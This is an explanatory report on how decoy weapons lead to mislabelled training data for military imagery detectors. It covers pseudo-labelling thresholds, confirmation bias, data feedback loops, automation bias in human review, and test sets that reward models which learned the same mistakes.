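A threshold may admit decoys more often than the launchers they imitate. With the cloud photographs, the 0.95 threshold favoured easy, visually distinctive pictures over ambiguous ones. Russian troops have put dummies in plain view and hidden the real weapons nearby, so the dummy may well be the easier picture.

However, a high confidence threshold can exclude decoys that labellers often mistook for launchers. Given enough data, a model's launcher probability for a recognisable decoy approaches the share of such decoys that labellers called launchers. If analysts correctly identified half of them, the model gives the remaining decoys of that design a probability of about 50 per cent, and a threshold of 0.95 excludes them all. To pass that threshold, the design must have fooled labellers at least 95 per cent of the time if the model's probabilities match real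 frequencies, though a somewhat lower rate could be enough if the model is overconfident, as many neural networks are. If a decoy's images are indistinguishable from a launcher's, the model must accept both at the same rate. The first row of the table therefore requires a decoy that differs visibly from a launcher but that labellers nearly always got wrong.

Newer methods vary the threshold. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts FixMatch, which uses one fixed threshold, with FlexMatch, which gives each class its own, and FreeMatch, whose threshold adjusts during training. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for classes the model has trouble with, so they aren't left out. A developer might welcome this for launchers, which are rare and hard to spot, but if their threshold drops to 0.7, a decoy that fooled labellers three times in four can be pseudo-labelled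 as a launcher.

Some methods set the threshold using an estimate of how often the pseudo-labels are wrong. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) explains that the usual estimate is too low because it compares the model's predictions with the labels the model trained on, which the model can memorise. *CW-BASS v2* instead measures errors on labelled images held back from training. That works for ordinary mistakes, but not for dummies if those in the held-back images are mislabelled too.

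A separate confidence threshold for each group of similar examples would suit decoys better. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) does this for networks of linked items, where a language model supplied the seed labels and made more mistakes in some clusters than in others. With images, a developer could require higher confidence for objects that resemble a dummy, but only after someone has found out that the dummy exists.

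Dividing the labelling between people and models may also keep analysts from seeing dummies. *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning* (Schröder and Heyer, 2024) describes a common arrangement in which people label the examples the model is least certain about, and the model labels those it is most certain about. *Label Less, Learn More* (2026) applies the first half of this to satellite images. In each of five rounds, people label the 200 images the model is least certain about. The Etegent system would likewise have sent difficult images to a person. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, but they never see a dummy that the model labels as a launcher with 97 per cent probability.

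### Confirmation bias

The example so far assumes the model stays fixed while it labels the archive. In practice, the model also changes as it learns from its own output. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes confirmation bias, in which a network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and then resists change.

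One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. A network received the correct labels for only 500 images and supplied the rest itself, updating its pseudo-labels after each pass through the data. It misclassified 52 per cent of the validation images, and the confidence it assigned to its wrong answers rose during training. A network trained on the 500 labels alone had a test error of about 44 per cent. That second network had additional safeguards against memorising its training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but plain pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images.

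Two changes greatly reduced the error. The first was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70 per cent truck and 30 per cent ship gets the label "70 per cent truck, 30 per cent ship". Training on such blends makes a network less confident, and the error fell to 32 per cent. The second change was to put more correct labels in each batch. The network processed images in batches of 100, and with only 500 labelled images, a batch contained on average about one correct label. When Arazo and colleagues put at least 16 in every batch and kept mixup, the error fell to 14 per cent. With 4,000 correct labels, confirmation bias already mattered much less, and the same two changes reduced the error from 11 to 7 per cent.

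Both remedies depend on a correct seed set. If a tenth of the seed's launcher labels are on decoys, showing the model the seed labels more often also shows it the decoys more often. Blending two images labelled "launcher" gives another image labelled "launcher", even if one of them shows a decoy.

Pseudo-labelling produces more errors when the classes are similar. Wang and colleagues ran FixMatch on bird photographs with 15 per cent of the labels. As they increased the number of species from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and the model's test accuracy dropped rapidly. Telling a launcher from a decoy is probably more like telling two kinds of sparrow apart than telling a ship from a frog.

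In the experiments above, the original labels were correct. Chen and colleagues instead studied DivideMix, a method for datasets whose original labels are partly wrong. It treats a label as suspect if the model's loss on it is high, and replaces suspect labels with pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10 with 90 per cent random noise, the network seldom repeated the wrong labels it had been given. But throughout training, it replaced the wrong labels on a large share of the images with different wrong ones and then learned from those.

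Their own method doesn't discard suspect labels. It trains on a weighted average,

w × original label + (1 − w) × pseudo-label

where w is the estimated probability that the original label is correct. It also trains two networks, each of which estimates w for the other. This left far fewer wrong corrections. Yet the estimate of w still comes from the size of the penalty, and a consistently mislabelled dummy gives only a small penalty once the networks have learned to call it a launcher. The method would then trust the false label.

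If the model already takes a decoy for a launcher, adding 1,800 pseudo-labels may change little at first. The cloud study found that its pseudo-labels mainly added pictures that the model already classified confidently. But the false pseudo-labels make the mistake harder to correct. Suppose analysts discover the decoy and add 200 correctly labelled images of it. If the only false labels are the 50 in the seed set, 80 per cent of the labels for this design are now correct, and the model can learn the right answer. With the pseudo-labels included, there are 1,850 false labels, and fewer than 10 per cent of the total are correct.

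Whether correcting the seed set removes the false labels therefore depends largely on how the developer stores the pseudo-labels. Arazo and colleagues' network recalculated them after every pass. In a system like that, correcting the seed set and retraining from scratch may remove most of the false labels, because the new model no longer assigns them. If the pseudo-labels have already been saved in a database as ordinary labels, the 1,800 errors stay there.

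### When self-training repairs wrong labels

A model can end up more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learned from, and there is a mathematical account of when this happens. Colin Wei, Kendrick Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that self-training repairs errors if the wrongly labelled images have enough correctly labelled neighbours. (This is not the group that studied mistakes by paid labellers.)

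Two images are neighbours if small changes, such as a crop or a slight shift in brightness, can make them nearly identical. The training method penalises the model for disagreeing with the pseudo-labels and for giving different answers to slightly altered versions of an image. If the first model wrongly labelled one truck a launcher but correctly labelled the similar trucks in neighbouring images, the model being trained gets the lowest penalty by overruling the mistake and calling them all trucks. That contradicts only one pseudo-label, whereas calling them all launchers would contradict all the others.

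The proof needs three conditions. The first model must mislabel less than a third of each true class. Any small group of images within a class must have a neighbourhood in that class more than three times as large as the group itself. The ratio of the two sizes is the expansion factor, c. And images from different classes must seldom be neighbours. If e is the error rate of the pseudo-labels, and μ is a limit on the share of images that a small change could push across a class boundary, the new model's error is at most

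2e / (c − 1) + 2cμ / (c − 1)

With e = 10 per cent, c = 5 and μ = 0, the error falls to 5 per cent or less. If μ is 1 per cent, the limit rises to 7.5 per cent.

To test whether real pictures behave like this, the researchers used an image generator. When a classifier got one of the generated images wrong, they could usually find a correctly classified neighbour among the images the generator could produce. The nearest pictures in the training set were much further away. The condition is therefore plausible for the full range of possible pictures, but not for the limited sample in any training set.

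Decoys can violate each condition. If the class list includes "decoy", the first condition applies to decoys as a class. In the archive example, the model labelled at least 90 per cent of the archive's decoys as launchers, above the limit of a third, even though only 10 per cent of the seed's launcher labels were wrong.

If dummies have no class of their own, they belong to a broad class of things that aren't launchers, along with trucks and sheds, and may well make up less than a third of it. But dummies from one workshop look like each other and not much like trucks, so their neighbours are mostly other mislabelled dummies. The neighbourhood is therefore hardly larger than the group, and c is close to 1 instead of above 3. A dummy that copies a launcher more closely has neighbours outside the group, but these are real launchers, which breaks the condition that classes be separate. Training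 the model to treat neighbours alike then pulls the dummy further towards "launcher".

None of this proves that self-training will multiply the error. Colin Wei and colleagues show that their conditions are sufficient for repair, but a model might succeed without them. Still, the theory explains how a developer could be misled, because self-training may fix thousands of scattered slips while leaving every dummy mislabelled. Overall accuracy would rise, and the developer would reasonably conclude that the method works.

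A group of wrong labels with no correct neighbours needs evidence from somewhere else. Haghighi and colleagues had this problem with microscope images, in which coloured spots spell out barcodes. They knew which barcodes could exist, so they multiplied the model's probabilities by probabilities based on that list before assigning pseudo-labels. A radar image could do the same job for launchers. Suppose the model gives an object a 95 per cent probability of being a launcher, but separate radar evidence puts it at 10 per cent. If launchers and dummies were equally likely beforehand and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined probability is

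(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

and the object no longer gets over the threshold. A few correct labels can also help. *VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer under Source-Free Constraints for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) found that complex backgrounds and crowded scenes made pseudo-labels worse in overhead images, and that a small amount of labelled data corrected some of the errors.

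### Feedback over many generations

A model's labels can also end up in a later model's training data without anyone deciding to use self-training. This happens when analysts file the model's detections in a database and developers later build a training set from that database.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this gets out of hand. In each round, the dataset gains m examples that people labelled and k that the current model labelled, and developers train a new model on everything so far. Suppose that each model exaggerates a bias in its training data by at most δ. However many rounds follow, the total drift is then at most

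δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is 2 percentage points, the drift is at most 10 points when the model labels four fifths of the new examples, and at most 4 points when it labels half.

The drift was tiny in one 90-round experiment on a dataset in which half of the pictures were dogs. When the model labelled four fifths of the pictures in each round, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by 0.8 points. When it labelled half, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset kept growing.

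In the second experiment, the models overused a label that was already common. The experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking, chosen so that about 70 per cent of the people were labelled "female". The first model gave that label 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when the model labelled four fifths of the new examples, and 95 per cent even when people labelled half of them.

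Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the mechanism with pictures of hospital staff who could be either doctors or nurses. If two thirds of them are labelled "nurse" and nothing in the images distinguishes doctors from nurses, a model that always picks the more likely label will label all of them "nurse". Launcher look-alikes can be ambiguous in the same way. If analysts labelled 70 per cent of them as launchers, a detector that always picks the most likely class will label all of them as launchers, raising the share from 70 to 100 per cent in a single round. A model that picked each label in proportion to its probability would keep the share at 70 per cent. Some image classifiers come close to doing this on their own, which is probably why the dogs caused so little trouble.

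The formula gives less protection against decoys than it seems to, because it measures drift away from the human labels. If analysts keep labelling the dummies as launchers, even a perfectly stable loop preserves their mistake. The formula also assumes the mix of images stays the same, but an opponent who sees that decoys work can build more. Finally, m should count only labels that people made themselves, because an analyst who accepts a model's suggestion may be adding to k.

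Developers can control the ratio only if they know which labels came from a model. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google's researchers began to watermark the company's machine translations so that their translation models wouldn't train on them. Similarly, NGA automatically annotates its intelligence products to record whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result, according to a Breaking Defense article reposted by Station HYPO. If that annotation stays attached when a report becomes a label, a developer could leave out the machine-made labels.

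### Unlabelled images that an opponent can influence

Carlini (2021) found in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker could make a trained model misclassify a chosen picture by adding specially made images amounting to 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data. Comparable attacks on labelled data needed about 1 per cent. Carlini attributes the difference to people reviewing unlabelled data less, because checking every image would take as much work as labelling it. The more accurate training methods were also easier to manipulate, so more accurate methods alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Carlini proposes two defences that partly work.

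The 0.1 per cent figure doesn't apply to decoys, because Carlini's attacker can edit digital images and see part of the training set, and a decoy builder can do neither. But decoys exploit the same weakness, because an army that photographs enemy territory collects scenes that the enemy arranged, and self-training adds those scenes to the training set with little or no review.

### One labelling model, many datasets

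Developers increasingly label data with a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data and used for many tasks. The best known for labelling is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in almost any picture. *Segment Anything for Satellite Imagery* (Scribano and Govi, 2025) mentions SAMRS, a large collection of overhead images whose labels came from SAM.

SAM finds outlines but doesn't name what is inside them, so developers pair it with a model that processes text. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave a version of SAM the prompts "building", "roof" and "school", filtered the results by size and shape, and got thousands of boxes without manual labelling. *SatEdit* (2026) uses a more careful process in which SAM proposes outlines in satellite images, a second model names the objects,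 and people correct the names.

Decoys cause label errors at the naming step. SAM can outline a plywood launcher well, but the second model has to name it, and *SAM2Auto* (2025) warns that such models bring biases from their original training into specialised fields. A model trained on millions of everyday photographs and very few images of inflatable missile launchers will presumably go by a decoy's outline and label it a real launcher.

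Large labelling models are also too slow to run on a small drone. *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to have the large model label the images and then train a small model on those labels. The small model then also learns the large model's mistakes.

When a model self-trains on one archive, an error stays in one dataset until somebody shares it. If ten developers use the same foundation model to label vehicles, all ten datasets can contain the same error from the start. A developer who checks one of them against another may then take their agreement as confirmation. None of these studies tested its labelling model on decoys, so how often this would happen is unknown. It would be most likely with a model trained on analysts' reports, of the kind NGA is now training, because that model could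 have learned the analysts' mistake about a particular dummy and not just a general tendency to label launcher shapes as launchers.

Automatic labels can have this problem even when they don't come from a neural network. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) labelled satellite images with 37 kinds of object from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. The map is sparse in rural areas and sometimes older or newer than the image, so every dataset made this way can have the same gaps.

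*Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) tested a compromise that combines existing labels with a foundation model. A detector that accepts any class name proposes objects, and the method then spreads the existing labels to objects that look similar. In a search for missing or badly placed boxes in four standard datasets, the method beat the detector alone on two and did worse on the other two. It did best where the original labels had few errors and worst where they differed a lot from a corrected version, because spreading the original labels also spreads their bias. If one of those labels is on a dummy, the method would probably spread it to other dummies, because they look most like the first.

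## Does a human check on the model's suggestions stop the error?

A reviewer who catches a model's everyday mistakes may still accept a decoy labelled "launcher", and seeing that label can make the mistake more likely. In experiments that showed people wrong suggestions, some accepted answers they would probably have rejected on their own. Having people check a model's suggestions can therefore leave more decoys mislabelled than having them label the images without a model.

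### Four ways to share the work

Many annotators start from boxes that a model has already drawn. *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (2020) describes the cycle. A detector proposes boxes for a batch of images, a person removes the false ones and adds any that are missing, and the corrected batch helps to train the next version of the detector. For a person who makes no mistakes, the work comes to

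additions = true objects × (1 − recall)

removals = boxes drawn × (1 − precision)

where recall is the share of true objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right.

Suppose a batch contains 100 real launchers. The detector draws 120 launcher boxes, 90 of them on launchers, 20 on decoys and 10 on sheds. A perfect annotator would add 10 boxes and remove 30. An annotator who falls for the decoys removes only the 10 sheds, so 110 of the 120 boxes survive. The detector's recorded precision is then 92 per cent, but its true precision is 75 per cent. A false box also stays in place unless the annotator decides to remove it and clicks.

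A quicker method is to show people a proposed label and ask whether it is right. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, searched the web for each class name and paid workers to pick out the results that contained such an object. The workers didn't know what the other classes were. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) repeated this task on 10,000 of the pictures, but asked about several possible labels for each one. For nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. When workers saw the likely labels side by side and had to pick one per object, they chose far fewer labels.

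In the original task, many of the labels therefore came from the search engine, and the workers only confirmed them. Some of the overlap is harmless, because more than a fifth of the pictures show objects from several classes, and a few classes are practically synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". The workers also weren't experts, but people had most trouble with similar classes, and a launcher and its dummy are as similar as the opponent can make them. An annotator who has to choose between "launcher", "decoy", "tanker truck" and "can't tell" at least has to consider the alternatives.

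*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a statistical correction for this tendency to say yes. If A is the share of annotators who accept the proposed class and δ measures their bias towards accepting, the corrected share is, in simplified form,

(A − δ) / (1 − δ)

Suppose a developer estimates δ at 10 per cent from ordinary objects, and 65 per cent of annotators accept "launcher" for a dummy. The corrected share is 61 per cent, so "launcher" remains the majority label. The developer would need to measure δ on dummies, which is possible only after someone has identified some dummies as such.

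Developers can save more time by sending people only the doubtful items. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) did this when it relabelled 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers kept the original label wherever every model's prediction matched it, which left 24,889 pictures for people to check. This is reasonable for ordinary slips, but if the models had all learned the same mistake from the original labels, their predictions would match the wrong label and nobody would check the picture.

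Suppose a model labels 80 decoys "launcher", 60 of them with more than 95 per cent confidence, and reviewers reject 35 per cent of the false labels they see. If they see all 80, they remove 28. If they see only the 20 with lower confidence, they remove 7 and leave 73. Those 7 rejections also provide no information about the other 60 labels, because the reviewers saw none of the high-confidence errors.

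People who use a deployed detector can also send back corrections. This feedback could help because someone in the field may see the object from closer up or know that it hasn't moved for a month. Its effect depends on how the system treats detections that users neither confirm nor reject. If the system stores them as correct, a busy operator who ignores a detection of a dummy launcher has in effect labelled the dummy as real.

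Users are also less likely to correct what the model has missed, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which an AI system wrongly marked some breast X-rays as free of cancer. The median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An analyst could overlook a camouflaged launcher in the same way if the model has not drawn a box around it.

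### From 30 wrong labels to 58

Suppose annotators who work without a model mislabel 30 per cent of decoys as launchers. A model then wrongly suggests "launcher" for 80 per cent of the decoys, and the annotators accept 65 per cent of those suggestions. For the other 20 per cent the model suggests nothing, and the annotators make their usual 30 per cent of errors. The share of mislabelled decoys is now

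0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.58

The error rate nearly doubles even though the annotators reject more than a third of the false suggestions. In this example, annotators would make the mistake 30 per cent of the time without suggestions, so suggestions do harm whenever annotators accept more than 30 per cent of the false ones. If they accept more than 55 per cent, most of the labels on these decoys are wrong, and the next model trained on these labels learns the mistake.

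The example now adds 900 real launchers to the 100 decoys. Unaided annotators recognise 90 per cent of the launchers. The model suggests "launcher" for 95 per cent of them, and annotators accept 98 per cent of these correct suggestions. When the model makes no suggestion, the table counts that as "not a launcher". The calculation assumes that unaided annotators make their mistakes independently of the model.

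| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all 1,000 objects | 88% | 92% |
| Labels that match the model, all objects | 81% | 91% |
| Labels that match the model, decoys only | 38% | 66% |
| Decoys labelled "launcher" | 30% | 58% |
| Decoys labelled "launcher" by a majority of three | 22% | 62% |

A developer who doesn't know which objects are decoys can see only the second row, where agreement between people and the model has risen by ten points. The labels look better, and on average they are, because the suggestions help with the real launchers, which far outnumber the decoys. But if the developer tests the model against these labels, it will seem to label 66 per cent of the decoys correctly, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

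A majority vote of three people who saw the model's suggestions makes the labels worse, because most annotators accept the false suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often measure the quality of assisted labels by how well annotators agree, which can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

An experiment with knee X-rays shows how much the measured benefit of AI assistance can depend on the reference labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students to look for signs of arthritis in 50 images, once with an AI assistant and once without, at least four weeks apart. The assistant had been trained on labels from a public collection, and the researchers chose the images so that it matched those labels 70 per cent of the time.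 Measured against the same collection's labels, the students scored 60.4 per cent without the assistant and 65.3 per cent with it.

A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to judge. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the 23 ambiguous images, where the assistant steered students towards the collection's labels.

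The panel may not have been closer to the truth, since its members often disagreed with one another. The smaller gain also came mainly from leaving out the ambiguous images rather than relabelling the rest. Even so, the experiment points to a risk for military datasets. A detector trained on analysts' old labels may steer new annotators towards the same judgements about ambiguous vehicles, and a test against the old labels will then show an improvement.

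### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

The 65 per cent in the example is invented, and measured rates vary widely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

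When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group gave the correct grade 19.8 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent and the very experienced 45.5 per cent.

That gap combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the help given by right ones, and the experiment can't separate the two because every reading came with a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. A suggestion can also shift a grade on a scale more easily than a choice between "launcher" and "decoy".

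A smaller study compared readings with and without AI, on a task closer to the decoy problem. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

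Experience seems to help people catch a model's errors, at least in medicine. That matters for NGA, where Kurland and colleagues found a skill gap between senior and junior analysts. But radiologists have learned from later tests that many look-alikes were harmless, while an imagery analyst may have spent years looking at launchers without ever learning which were dummies.

People also catch some kinds of error more easily than others. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The workers caught 82 per cent of typing errors and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a correct figure. Reviewers can spot a shed labelled "launcher" at a glance, much as the workers spotted typing errors. Recognising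 a dummy requires knowing what a real launcher should look like, so the comparison suggests that reviewers will miss many more dummies.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that online workers leaned towards a language model's suggested labels in a task without clear-cut answers. These workers were not specialists, and the paper leaves open whether experts would do so less.

Two experiments used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, participants usually received advice, which could be wrong, from what was presented as an AI system or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

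In this experiment, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answer after AI advice about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. But participants had identified only about half of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing between two options, and taking advice can be sensible for someone who is guessing.

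In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages also count rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, they estimate about 8 and 18 per cent.

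The paper probably also overstates how often both groups rejected correct AI advice. It reports about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than blind trust. It describes these as cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but its count of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the 524 or so expected if it had included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

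The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public, which may be because they were good at the task. They had got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests are sound, but analysts might trust a detector too much if it was tested on mislabelled decoys.

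| Who | Task | Wrong answers when the suggestion was wrong | When they saw the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Grade a breast X-ray | 80% | While judging |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Grade a breast X-ray | 55% | While judging |
| Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | Spot an error that takes understanding | 69% | While judging |
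| Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | Spot a typing error | 18% | While judging |
| Young, educated public (Kahn and colleagues) | Identify an aircraft | 18% switched to the wrong answer | After answering |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Identify an aircraft | 8% switched to the wrong answer | After answering |

The 65 per cent in the example is close to the results for hard judgements made while the suggestion was visible. The rates for aircraft are much lower, partly because they leave out people who were wrong before they received the advice. None of these experiments tested imagery analysts or used objects built to deceive, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

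### When the model is right and the person is wrong

The same tendency to accept suggestions is useful when they are right, as many are. Judged by the collection's labels, the students in the knee experiment changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the assistant's answer. Beck and colleagues note that checking a model's labels can cost less than labelling by hand and be more accurate than using the model alone. An army that faces few decoys could reasonably accept a few more mislabelled dummies to get many more correctly labelled launchers.

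Assistance can also make labels more consistent, because annotators see the same suggestion instead of each relying on their own habits. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which the errors that remained after assistance were more systematic, while people working alone made more random ones. Systematic errors are worse when labeling decoys, because a model learns a consistent mistake much more easily than a random one.

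A model can also use information that the annotators don't have. Suppose the annotators have only photographs, while the model also uses radar or infrared images and correctly suggests "decoy" for 80 per cent of the decoys. If the annotators overrule 10 per cent of these suggestions and mislabel the other decoys at their usual rate of 30 per cent, the overall error rate on decoys falls to 14 per cent. The model can help in this way only if its training labels came from more than photographs.

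The annotators also have to believe the model when the photograph looks like a perfect launcher. If they overrule 30 per cent of its correct suggestions, the gain disappears. As an example of misplaced distrust, Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

### When the labels train the next model

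*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a model influences the labels later used to retrain it. Its main example is a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die within 48 hours. If the model wrongly predicts death, doctors may switch the patient from curative treatment to comfort care, and the patient may die as a result. The record then appears to confirm the prediction. The paper calls this cycle error amplification because each retraining can strengthen the model's earlier mistakes.

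Label errors are easier to correct in the military case in one respect, because labeling a dummy as a launcher doesn't change the object, and somebody may still be able to find out what it was.

In the simulations, a false alarm becomes the recorded label with probability p, and every other label is correct. The researchers trained models on the oldest of about 31,000 hospital records and retrained them year by year. Most runs set p to 1, the worst case, in which nobody ever corrects a false alarm. The models got worse at predicting true outcomes, although their scores against the corrupted labels could look stable or even improve. When the initial false alarm rate was 20 per cent, larger networks deteriorated faster because they fitted the false labels more closely.

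A model with a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, half of whose errors people corrected at random, did considerably better over the years than a model with a rate of 10 per cent and no corrections, although both started with about the same number of false labels. The second model had reached its lower rate through a stricter threshold, which removes only borderline mistakes, while random correction also removes confident ones. Reviewing only low-confidence suggestions has the same weakness as the stricter threshold. However, people don't correct decoys at random. They catch the crude ones and miss the convincing ones, which the next model then learns from.

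In the earlier example, suppose that developers train the next model mainly on the new labels, that it can tell the decoys from launchers, and that it suggests the most common label for each type of object. Because 58 per cent of the labels on the decoys are wrong, the next model suggests "launcher" for all of them. If annotators still accept 65 per cent of its suggestions, the error rate rises to 65 per cent and stays there. If they had worked without suggestions, only 30 per cent of the labels would have been wrong, and the next model would have learned the correct label.

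The error rate could rise further if annotators come to trust the model more. Earlier simulations in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, 2020) included changes in doctors' trust in the model. They also showed that AUC, a common overall score, can be misleading when a model influences its own labels, and that the false alarm rate is a more reliable warning sign.

Hospitals often test a new model in a silent trial, in which doctors don't see its predictions. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial can't detect error amplification. Testing a detector on images that analysts had labelled without its help couldn't detect it either, because the test wouldn't show how the detector changes their labels.

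### Which choices decide the outcome

The most important choice is probably whether annotators judge an object before or after they see the model's suggestion. Suppose annotators in the example label each object first, and then switch from right to wrong as often as people did in the aircraft experiment. At first they mislabel 30 of every 100 decoys. The model wrongly suggests "launcher" for 56 of the other 70. If annotators follow those suggestions 8 per cent of the time, as the cadets did, the error rate rises to about 35 per cent. If they follow them 18 per cent of the time, as the public did, it rises to about 40 per cent. In both cases most labels are still correct, and the next model can learn from them.

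This combines results from different tasks, so the exact figures mean little. Judging first also loses most of the time that suggestions save. Adam and colleagues therefore propose it for only a random fraction of cases, with the expert's opinion recorded before and after the prediction appears. The difference shows how much the model influences people, but not whether both opinions are wrong.

Rejecting a suggestion should also be easy. When Beck and colleagues required workers to enter the right value for every figure they marked as wrong, the workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. This trade-off may be worse for decoys, since an annotator can suspect that something is wrong with a launcher without being able to say what it is. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*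 (2025) recommends including in-between classes, which would let that annotator record the doubt.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect, and neither did showing workers three wrong suggestions at the start to make them wary. Their attitudes mattered more. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

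Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Showing the probability should help with doubtful detections, but it could backfire when the model labels a dummy "launcher" with 97 per cent probability. It may also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed only their confidence level, mostly because they trusted the AI system more than their own first judgement. An analyst could change "probable launcher" to "confirmed launcher" for the same reason.

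In any workflow, a second review helps most when the reviewer has evidence beyond the original photograph, such as a radar image.

Labels that people made before the model existed are worth keeping, even if some of them are wrong. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, frequent retraining did extra harm when older data dropped out of the training set, but not when the original data stayed in. For newer labels, the file should record the annotator's first answer, the model's suggestion and whether anyone clicked to accept it. If it stores only the final label, such as "launcher", developers can't tell a box that an analyst studied for ten minutes from one that nobody touched.

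## Can these errors be found and corrected?

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains dummies labelled "launcher" can look at the model's test scores and run software that searches for wrong labels. Both checks take little effort, but they only compare labels with other labels, so they can catch a mistake that conflicts with the rest of the dataset but usually miss a dummy that fooled most labellers. To find those dummies, the developer needs evidence from outside the image and records detailed enough to trace every label that a dummy has affected.

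### A perfect score on a wrong test

Suppose a test set has 1,000 objects labelled "launcher", and 150 of them are dummies that fooled the analysts. Model A was trained on labels from the same analysts and classifies all 1,000 objects as launchers. Model B was trained on better labels and recognises 120 of the dummies as dummies.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured precision | 100% | 100% |
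| Measured recall | 100% | 88% |
| True precision | 85% | 97% |
| True recall | 100% | 100% |

Anyone who goes by the test scores will choose model A, because the test counts B's 120 correct answers about dummies as missed launchers.

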